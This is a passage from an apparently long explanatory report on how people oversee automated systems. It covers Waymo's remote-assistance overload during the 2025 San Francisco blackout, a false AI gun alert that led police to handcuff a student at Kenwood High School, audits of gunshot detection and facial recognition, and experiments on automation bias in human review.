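*Introducing ROADS* (2025) reports an experiment in which people guided automated vehicles past road works. Participants could handle multiple requests in parallel, within limits, and were more satisfied with two requests than with one. They were alert and rested, whereas remote assistance specialists at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, work 12-hour day or night shifts with breaks, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). A ratio of machines to supervisors measured in a short experiment may not hold near the end of such a shift.

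### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But in some cases the software first requests confirmation from a remote agent, and the car waits until it gets an answer.

Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services in the state. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area at some point. The first signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars handled them without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above normal, answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. At about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service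 and stepped up efforts to park the cars or call them back to the depot.

This is what a load above 1 would look like. The number of requests had changed between noon and 5 p.m., but the cars' design had not. The rates are unknown because Waymo has not published how many requests it received or how many agents were working that day. The figure of 70 agents dates from two months later.

In the same 11 hours, the fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help, as the regulator defines them. The car then continued by itself in over 96 per cent of cases, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo says that not all of these stops involved dark signals. Some may have resulted from congestion, other drivers' behaviour or routine events such as a crowded merge, and the company cannot be certain that the car needed remote help without an expert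 review of each stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published a few days after the blackout, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage. It also refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that seems to be the number of stops, since some cars must have stopped more than once.

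The 96 per cent figure measures how the stops ended, not how long they lasted. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. The effects also depended on where a car stopped. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo vehicles directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

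A second queue, on Waymo's hotline for first responders, made this worse. City dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to testimony in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Emergency crews could see which cars were in the way, but the city could not quickly reach anyone at the company to have them moved. Waymo's representative told the hearing that the company "did not perform well in that regard" and now keeps a line open for large events.

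The order in which agents take requests also matters. The legal scholar Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Answering the second car in a line doesn't help until the first one moves, so a system that treats every car separately can waste its agents' time. Smith speculated that poor management of requests could cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone would. Waymo later confirmed the overload but not this mechanism. Smith also questioned whether stopping in a traffic lane is an acceptable fallback at all.

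### Asking people less often

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. The company says it introduced confirmation checks as a precaution in its early days and is now adapting them to a larger fleet. It can mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and lets them cross dark junctions with fewer requests. Staff also get an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can respond sooner.

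In the hypothetical fleet, reducing requests would work much better than hiring. If the 800 affected cars sent a request every 20 minutes instead of every 5, total requests would fall to about 77 a minute and the load to 0.55. Without that reduction, the company would need 99 agents just to stop the queue from growing and 123 to bring the load down to 0.8, and the extra agents would have to start work within minutes.

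When cars send fewer requests for confirmation, people check fewer individual crossings but may have more control over the fleet. A confirmation that arrives after several minutes can make a junction more dangerous, and agents busy approving routine crossings are not available to help a car that is blocking an ambulance. Staff who know the extent of a power cut can also use that information, which no single car has, to set one rule for a whole district instead of approving each crossing.

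The risk is that a mistake in the rule then affects every car in the district. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, where a car following the four-way-stop rule could drive against an officer's signal. Such cases still justify a request to a person. The discarded checks provided safety when an agent's answer kept a car from crossing when it shouldn't have, but Waymo has not published how often that happened. If it almost never happened, the checks mostly took up time, but a rate of once in every 500 requests would make removing them harder to justify.

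Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. This offers some support for the company's approach, since many of the requests may be unnecessary. But cars that sent confirmation requests at dark junctions waited for a reply, so agents should answer these requests first. Waymo told the city that it had created a triage system for operational problems.

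The letter also says that requests per mile are falling and that staffing levels will change accordingly. This could recreate the original problem, because if a company halves its staff each time ordinary requests halve, each agent's normal workload stays the same but half as many people are on duty when the next blackout comes. Two months before the San Francisco blackout, Rudin and colleagues had recommended staffing ratios that adapt to changing conditions. They also advised companies to treat remote assistance as safety-critical until evidence shows that it introduces no safety risks. For a city, the number of agents a company can call in at short notice may matter more than its average staffing ratio.

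### When the agent gives the wrong answer

Even an agent who answers promptly can make a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating a case in Austin, Texas, described in its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, though there was no crash.

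The car had been the first vehicle to stop for the bus, but it then passed the bus illegally because it followed the remote agent's wrong answer. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the error was not unique to the remote system. The board's preliminary findings include neither a reason for the agent's answer nor a probable cause, so the case is not evidence of overload. It does count against the idea that more confirmations always make a fleet safer. It also casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their software will reject unsafe advice.

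A month before the incident, Waymo had told regulators it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software, after earlier reports of its cars passing school buses. The safety board later began investigating another Austin case, from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

### What regulators can find out

In February 2026 Senator Edward J. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked seven companies about remote assistance: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven refused to disclose how often their cars need help, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Only Waymo had agents overseas. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, where they must hold a local driving licence but not an American one. Tesla's operators can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per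 hour, which takes more attention than answering a question. The report found no federal standards for any of these operations.

Load cannot be calculated without the number of requests. Waymo told Markey that the raw number is not material to understanding how well its software performs, but it also said in its letter that it tracks requests by city and time of day to make sure it has enough staff. A regulator checking whether Waymo has enough staff would need the same data, including the figures for the busiest hours.

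The report covers latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and agent, in more detail. Average one-way latency ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Such delays may matter when the scene is changing quickly, but the long delay in San Francisco was the wait for a free agent, which latency does not include. Markey had asked for both the average and the worst-case time before a person begins to deal with a request. Waymo replied that the average time to an answer is "a matter of seconds", which may well be true over a year that includes one evening of long waits.

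On 31 March the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, to investigate the companies' practices. He was also preparing a bill that would set standards for operators' location, qualifications and latency, and impose reporting requirements. Waymo, however, told the California commission in its January filing that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's current rule-making to address. It also opposed a required response time for passenger support, arguing that staffing needs change as a fleet grows.

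California took stronger action in November 2026, but for other reasons. Three of Waymo's driverless cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways until the company shows that it has corrected the problems. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market where it offered them. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department noted that the company had already taken corrective measures after similar incidents in May.

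The department's stated reasons concern how the cars drove, not how many agents were on duty. More agents would help only if the software detected that it needed help and sent a request. Otherwise, someone else has to notice the error, and Waymo's agents do not watch the cars continuously. Rudin and colleagues suggest that agents or supervisors could check each vehicle periodically and watch more closely as it approaches places where incidents are common. Both measures would use some of the time companies save by having agents respond only to requests.

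## How a sensor alert becomes a police response

Police forces and schools use software to monitor cameras and microphones because nobody can watch thousands of cameras at once. The software flags an image or a sound, and people decide whether it calls for a response, much as Waymo's agents look at a car only when its software sends a request. A mistake can end with armed officers confronting someone who has done nothing wrong.

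An alert typically passes through five steps. Each step gives the next person something to act on, but details can be lost along the way. Alerts from licence-plate readers, which check passing cars against lists of wanted vehicles, follow much the same sequence.

| Step | What it adds | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A possible gun, gunshot or wanted face, with a time and place | What happened before and after the flagged moment |
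| Verification | A person's judgement of the image or recording | The reviewer's doubts, if the only choices are to validate or cancel |
| Notification | More people who know, some of them familiar with the place | Later corrections, if some recipients miss them |
| Dispatch | Officers, an address and a short description | Where the report came from and how uncertain it was |
| Encounter | What officers see for themselves, and the person's explanation | The chance to explain calmly, once officers have drawn their guns |

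### Why most alerts about rare events are wrong

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts, or warnings about something that is not there, when it searches for something rare. Suppose cameras scan 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are on a police watch list. The software detects 90 per cent of the people on the list and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. That gives 90 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 8 per cent of the alerts are correct. The general formula is:

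share of alerts that are correct = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the proportion of people scanned who are on the list, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alert rate. If 10,000 of the million people were on the list instead of 100, the same software would produce 9,000 correct alerts and 990 false ones, so 90 per cent of the alerts would be correct. To work out how often its officers will respond to a false alert, a city therefore needs to know how common the target is where it puts the cameras, as well as the supplier's accuracy figures.

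People can change the balance by moving the threshold. The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition* explains that the software gives each comparison a similarity score and generates an alert when the score reaches a value the police have set. The table shows three settings for the same million people. The middle row repeats the example above, and the detection and false-alert rates in the other two rows are invented.

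| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alert rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 1% | 99 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| High | 70% | 0.001% | 70 | about 10 | 88% |

Compared with the middle setting, the low setting finds nine more wanted people but adds about 9,000 false alerts. The high setting removes nearly all the false alerts but misses another 20 wanted people. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires better software or better images.

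The right threshold depends on what happens after an alert. At the middle setting there are about 11 false alerts for each correct one. If police responded to all of them, a correct response would have to do at least 11 times as much good as a wrong one does harm for the policy to do more good than harm overall. That is easy to achieve if an officer only glances at a photograph, and much harder if several officers point guns at someone.

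This is why a human reviewer checks alerts before they reach the police. If a reviewer passes 95 per cent of the correct alerts and 5 per cent of the false ones, about 86 correct and 50 false alerts remain, and the share that are correct rises from 8 to 63 per cent. Automation bias would reduce that gain, because a reviewer who tends to agree with the software passes more of its mistakes.

### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

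The public schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, use software from the company Omnilert to search camera images for guns. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the district introduced it in 2023 and now runs it on more than 7,000 cameras. District safety staff review each alert and either validate it and notify the police, or cancel it. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts, but only to keep them informed.

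On the evening of 20 October, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School for a ride home from football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. At 7:04 p.m. the software flagged him as possibly holding a gun. A company spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that Omnilert's monitoring team looked at the image, agreed that it appeared to show a gun and forwarded it within seconds. Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the county police.

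Between 7:05 and 7:06, two district safety officials and a police officer who works with the schools reviewed and cancelled the alert. Omnilert says everyone who received the alert also received the cancellation.

The principal, Kate Smith, did not notice it. She had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. At 7:17 she reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The police dispatched officers at 7:21, according to the students' lawsuit, as reported in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* (2026). The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

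At least six police cars came. The lawsuit says officers, many with guns drawn, ordered Allen and three friends to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. They found no gun. Allen told a local television station that he had wondered whether he was about to die (Tsui and Sottile, *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*).

The alert seems to have been worded with more certainty as it moved away from the people who had checked it. Smith told the resource officer in a message that the object "might not" be a weapon, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises reporting by the technology site Ars Technica. By the time the first officer arrived, the report was of a person with a weapon. The lawsuit also alleges that the responding officers had the picture of Allen but did not review it before drawing their guns, according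 to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*.

Omnilert blamed the alert on the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it, but Maryland's inspector general for education investigated and concluded that the position and angle of Allen's hand triggered it, not the bag itself. A better detector might have avoided the alert, but the district's reviewers had already corrected the error about 11 minutes before Smith contacted the resource officer.

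### Cancelling an alert everywhere

Correct verification fails if anyone who received the alert misses the cancellation. At Kenwood, the system sent the cancellation to the original recipients' phones. But the inspector general noted that a user who zoomed in on the student's hand in the video could overlook the cancellation text, The Baltimore Banner reported.

Forwarding an alert makes it harder to correct. The lawsuit says Smith sent a screenshot to the resource officer, who passed it on to the police. A screenshot still shows a possible gun after reviewers cancel the alert, and people who get it second-hand are not on the list to receive corrections. Ten police employees had received the original alert, so their department had a way to learn of the cancellation, but the officers driving to the school acted as if the alert still stood. The inspector general warned that the district loses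 control over alert notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. A dispatcher who had to check an alert's current status before sending officers could have caught the mistake.

The inspector general's report, released the month after the incident, recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts. It also recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. Senior school staff and police, it said, should train twice a year. Investigators could not confirm that administrators had attended the original training, because the district supplied no attendance logs. The district said it would adopt the recommendations and had retrained administrators and police that November.

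Training helps, but it relies on a worried principal remembering a procedure at the right moment. Charles County, also in Maryland, sends Omnilert alerts only to its security team, so a principal there has no unverified alert to forward. Its security director told the Banner that the district had no false positives, though he also described contacting the parents of children flagged with toy weapons. But when fewer people receive alerts, those inside a building with a real gunman may hear about the danger later.

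Baltimore County had another false alarm in November 2025, at Parkville High School. Police searched the premises and found no weapon, according to Hoodline's *False alarm at Parkville High School questions AI security in Baltimore County* (2025). A year later the district still used Omnilert in all its schools, its spokesperson said in TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026). The four Kenwood students sued the district, the police and the company on 17 November 2026, seeking damages and an order barring the district from using the software until it improves its training and protocols. Their lawyer says Smith overrode the cancellation, but the inspector general found that she had missed it. No court has ruled on the claims.

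The inspector general reported that fewer than 1 per cent of the district's thousands of alerts required anyone to notify the police. The lawsuit describes the other 99 per cent as false positives, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*, but this is misleading because a toy gun can set off a reasonable alert that needs no police. The students' lawyer puts the number of false positives at 12 a day across the county. If that is right, each of the 7,000 cameras would produce one only about every 19 months on average, but the district's reviewers would still have to deal with 12 a day.

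Omnilert says it sends anything that could be a firearm for review because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome, which is in effect an argument for a low threshold. A survivor of a January 2025 school shooting in Tennessee has sued the company because its software did not detect the attacker's handgun, according to Landymore, in *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* describes that gun as hidden, and lowering the threshold does not help software detect a gun that the camera cannot see.

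### Gunshots without a picture

Acoustic gunshot detection uses microphones on roofs and poles. The best-known system is ShotSpotter, made by the American company SoundThinking. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so a microphone 340 metres farther from a shot picks it up about a second later. Software uses these differences in arrival time to estimate where the shot came from. Company staff then listen to the recording and decide whether to alert the police. Officers get a time and a location but usually no description of a suspect, so anyone nearby may attract their attention.

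Two official audits found that most alerts led to no confirmed shooting or gun crime. For a 2021 report on ShotSpotter, Chicago's Office of Inspector General examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 and found evidence of a gun-related crime in police records for 9.1 per cent of them. A 2024 audit by New York City's comptroller included 940 alerts that police responded to in June 2023. Officers confirmed 13 per cent as shootings, classed 5 per cent as unfounded and could not confirm the remaining 82 per cent either way.

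The company replied to the Chicago report that its system was 97 per cent accurate, based on feedback from more than 120 customers. It also said that gunfire can occur without leaving physical evidence, which is fair, since a person may fire into the air and drive off before officers arrive. But the company's figure has a weakness, because officers who find nothing often can't tell whether the alert was wrong and so have no error to report. The auditors counted alerts that police could confirm, while the company counted alerts that customers had not reported as mistakes. Most of the unconfirmed alerts were not reported as mistakes either, which is how the same technology can score about 10 per cent on the auditors' measure and 97 per cent on the company's.

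Chicago's inspector general also found that frequent alerts in an area had changed how some officers treated people there. Some cited the area's history of alerts as part of their reason for stopping or searching someone. An unconfirmed alert can therefore affect people who were nowhere near the sound that triggered it.

### Live facial recognition in Britain

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watch list. When the software flags a possible match on Britain's railways, a police officer compares the images and decides whether to approach the person, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. Under British Transport Police policy (2026), a human being will always make that decision and determine the outcome. The EU's AI Act generally requires two people to verify a biometric match before anyone acts on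 it.

The false-alert rate is now far lower than the 0.1 per cent in the example above. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025 and recorded 10 false alerts, or about one in 300,000, according to its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). At that rate, a crowd of a million containing 100 wanted people would produce about three false alerts and 90 correct ones, assuming a 90 per cent detection rate, so about 96 per cent of alerts would be correct. Deployment records cited by South West Londoner show that the share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5 per cent in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025.

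The rail trial illustrates how most alerts can be false when few wanted people pass the cameras. Between February and July 2026, the British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London stations and received one alert, which was false. The trial had, if anything, fewer false alerts per face than the Metropolitan Police, even though its only alert was wrong. One alert is too few to estimate a rate, but the result is what the formula predicts when p is close to zero.

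Neither force's figures show how many people on the watch lists walked past undetected. Police can count false alerts because an officer looks into each one, but nobody checks the faces that didn't trigger an alert. A low false-alert rate could come from excellent software, a high threshold that lets many wanted people through, or both.

None of the 10 false alerts led to an arrest. Officers did not stop four of the people and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025) reported that eight of the 10 people were Black. The Metropolitan Police says that independent tests show consistent performance across demographic groups. Ten cases are too few to confirm or refute this, and a fair comparison would also need the ethnic make-up of the crowds and the watch lists.

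In an earlier case, the software wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime, to someone on a watch list. Officers held him for about 30 minutes, demanded fingerprint scans and threatened him with arrest. He says he showed them his passport and bank cards, but these did not convince them that the software was wrong. The officers at Kenwood lacked information that others had, but by Thompson's account, the officers who stopped him had better evidence than the match and still gave the match more weight. Requiring a human to decide whether to approach someone does little to prevent this unless officers also know what evidence should end the stop.

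Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the London policy in court, arguing that it left the police too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The High Court dismissed the case in April 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case*. The judges found that the policy constrained officers adequately, unlike the South Wales Police policy that the Court of Appeal ruled unlawful in 2020 for allowing too much discretion. They had heard no developed argument on discrimination and left open that a challenge with proper evidence might succeed.

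The ruling is about whether the written policy is lawful, so it does not endorse how officers treated Thompson. The police paid him a settlement, according to Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn't over*, and he plans to appeal. In September 2024, after the legal action began, the force narrowed its watch lists by removing broad categories such as victims and the associates of people on the list. In November 2026 the government announced plans for a specific law on police facial recognition and an independent body that could pause its use.

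### The case for acting on alerts

These systems do find people the police are looking for. London's police attribute 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 to live facial recognition. Those arrested include people suspected of rape and strangulation, and more than a quarter of the arrests involved violence against women and girls. Fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, according to LBC's *Top Met cop says national facial recognition 'watchlist' would be vital*. Foot (2026) reports in *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* that more than 470,000 people walked past the cameras during the pilot, which works out at about one arrest for every 2,700 people.

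An alert can also be useful without leading to an arrest. At Manchester's Caribbean Carnival in August 2026, 34 alerts led to 11 arrests, and in most of the other cases officers checked whether registered sex offenders were complying with their conditions. The cameras also helped to find a missing child, according to Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition* (2026). These figures don't measure how many of the people police would have found anyway. The rail trial cost more than £320,000 and took nearly 100 hours of police time, but none of its alerts led to an arrest.

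The main benefit of gunshot alerts is speed. Witnesses do not always call the police, and those who do may not know where the sound came from. An alert can get an ambulance moving sooner, but that benefit justifies only sending help, not searching people at the scene.

People also misidentify faces. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues asked trained passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14 per cent of the photographs that showed someone else. A police officer trying to recognise a suspect from memory has a harder task, so in many cases software may well be better at picking a wanted face out of a crowd.

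Human review of a facial recognition alert can fail because when the software makes a mistake, it usually picks someone who looks like the wanted person. The officer checking the alert then has to tell two similar strangers apart. A document or a fingerprint can confirm who the person is more reliably than a second look at the face, provided the officers are prepared to believe it.

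## What experiments show about people reviewing machine recommendations

An officer who checks a facial recognition alert can stop an innocent person because the software flagged them, or dismiss a correct match and let a wanted person go. Automation bias, or too much trust in the machine, makes the wrongful stop more likely. It also leads people to miss problems the machine did not flag. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people distrust a machine's advice and reject it even when it is more reliable than their own judgement.

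Wrongly trusting a machine and wrongly overriding it can both be deadly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement.

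### When review improves accuracy

Suppose a system makes yes-or-no decisions and a person reviews each one. Let a be the system's accuracy, w the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and c the share of right outputs that the reviewer spoils by changing them. Then:

accuracy after review = a + (1 − a) × w − a × c

Review therefore raises accuracy only if (1 − a) × w is greater than a × c.

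If a system is right 95 per cent of the time, it makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions. A reviewer who corrects 30 per cent of those errors but spoils 5 per cent of the right outputs removes 15 errors and adds 47 or 48, so accuracy falls from 95 to 91.75 per cent. Because right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, a reviewer would improve this system's accuracy only by being more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one.

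The same reviewer would raise the accuracy of a weaker system from 80 to 82 per cent. Review stops improving accuracy once the system alone is right just under 86 per cent of the time. A city that upgrades its software therefore can't assume that its old review procedure still helps.

Review can improve results much more easily when alerts concern rare events. In the earlier watch-list example, only 8 per cent of the alerts were correct, so a is 0.08, and even this mediocre reviewer would raise it to about 35 per cent. According to the formula, review does worst when staff check a long run of routine decisions that are nearly all correct.

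The formula counts every error as equally bad. In the 95 per cent example, the reviewer adds about 3.2 errors for each one corrected, but review could still be worthwhile if each correction prevents more than 3.2 times as much harm as a new error causes. Wrongly cancelling a fine costs a city a little money, while wrongly imposing one may cost a poor household its rent. Accuracy also isn't the only reason to have a reviewer, who can listen to the person affected, give reasons and answer for the result.

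The three quantities also change. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, so w may fall as a rises. And a can drop suddenly when a sensor fails. If a fault cut the system's accuracy from 95 to 60 per cent, the same reviewer would raise it to 69 per cent. One reason for review is that it protects against such faults, even if it lowers accuracy somewhat when the system is working normally.

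### Measuring what reviewers catch

Researchers can measure w and c only on cases where they know the right answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a greenhouse gas figure, supposedly extracted by an AI, which the worker had to accept or reject. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control the errors. They scored the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

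Workers caught 82 per cent of errors such as a mistyped digit, and about 77 per cent of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of the errors they could spot only by understanding the rules on which emissions count. One figure was correct, but recognising this required knowing an accounting distinction, and only 21 per cent of workers accepted it.

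Overall, the workers judged about two-thirds of the figures correctly, while the simulated AI was right in only three of the seven tables. The published rates imply that workers caught about two-thirds of the errors and, leaving out the accounting table, rejected roughly 10 per cent of the right figures. If they behaved the same way when reviewing a system that was 95 per cent accurate, accuracy would fall to about 89 per cent.

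In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, half the workers had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence of automation bias, because workers corrected fewer errors when doing so took extra effort. But these workers also wrongly changed fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent compared with 66 per cent for the others. The difference disappeared after adjusting for characteristics such as age and attitudes to AI. Making overrides harder means people override fewer figures, both wrong and correct. This might improve the results if the system is very accurate, but it also makes it harder for an official to help someone whose case the system got wrong.

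Workers with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptical workers did, while the chance of a bonus made no meaningful difference. Only the top tenth of workers received the bonus, which was just £0.75, so this is weak evidence about the effect of stronger incentives.

### Cadets, recruiters and police officers

Online workers have little at stake, and people with relevant training may review more carefully. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

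Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. The researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

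Military training may explain the gap, but the experiment can't establish that because the two groups also differed in other ways. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets knew more about AI. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice rounds. The public scored 52 per cent, which is close to guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

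The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. Judging by the number of rounds counted, this figure appears to include people who had already given the correct answer and had nothing to change, so it is weaker evidence of distrust than it seems.

A recommendation can also influence professionals who mostly ignore it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). One group decided alone, a second had advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the third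 group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women over men. The fair model removed this preference, while the discriminatory model turned it into a preference for men and also disadvantaged Italians. Even when a model clearly recommended one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, since most participants would have earned more by always following either model. But the models' small influence, repeated in the same direction over many decisions, was enough to change which group was favoured. In a summary, the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination.

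HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington hiring experiment in which participants picked three of five candidates to interview. Their choices reflected the racial bias that researchers had built into simulated AI suggestions.

Officials may also accept a recommendation because it agrees with what they already think. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested a mock predictive policing system on Dutch police officers, who trusted and followed its advice when it matched their professional intuition. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc showed participants predictions of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. Participants were no more inclined to follow an algorithm than a human expert. With either source, they tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped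 ethnic minority.

If reviewers mainly question outputs that surprise them, they will miss most of the errors that fit their own prejudices. The people most exposed to these errors are those the software is likely to flag and the officer is likely to suspect of wrongdoing.

### The call screeners who resisted wrong scores

The most encouraging evidence comes from real decisions at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where screeners decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20, based on the chance that a child would later be placed outside the home or be the subject of another report. If the placement score was 18 or more, a screener needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

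A software fault then made some scores wrong, mostly because database queries returned zeros. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied 11,802 reports. They recalculated what the tool should have shown and compared this with what the screeners did. Screeners sent investigators 66 per cent of all cases marked for mandatory investigation, but only 57 per cent of those the tool had marked by mistake.

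Screeners were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. The results of the investigations largely supported these choices. Social workers accepted for services more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated families in that range.

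This is good evidence that people can resist faulty machine recommendations, but the reviewers still sent most of the wrongly marked cases for investigation. Except among the highest scores, they showed little sign of noticing when a score was too high. Most of the errors were small. A score counted as wrong if it differed from what the tool should have calculated, and even a correctly calculated score may not match the child's true risk.

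De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why the screeners did well, but they suggest several reasons. The screeners knew what the caller had said, and they could open the original records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them. They had time to check those records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They could also overrule the tool, though sometimes only with a supervisor's approval. In the terms Sterz and colleagues use, the screeners had the knowledge and the power to intervene.

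Participants in the other experiments lacked some of these advantages. The cadets had only seconds. The online workers had the original table but often did not understand the rules. The recruiters saw exactly the same facts about each applicant as the discriminatory model, so they had no other evidence to correct it with. A city that wants useful review should therefore give staff a source of information that the software doesn't have. A reviewer who can phone the school is in a much stronger position than one who can only look at the same blurred frame as the gun detector.

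### Comparing people, machines and both together

Results vary widely between experiments. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier review for generative AI. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. They measured differences in standard deviations, which express a gap relative to how much individual results vary.

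| Comparison | Older AI (2024 review) | Generative AI (2026 review) |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

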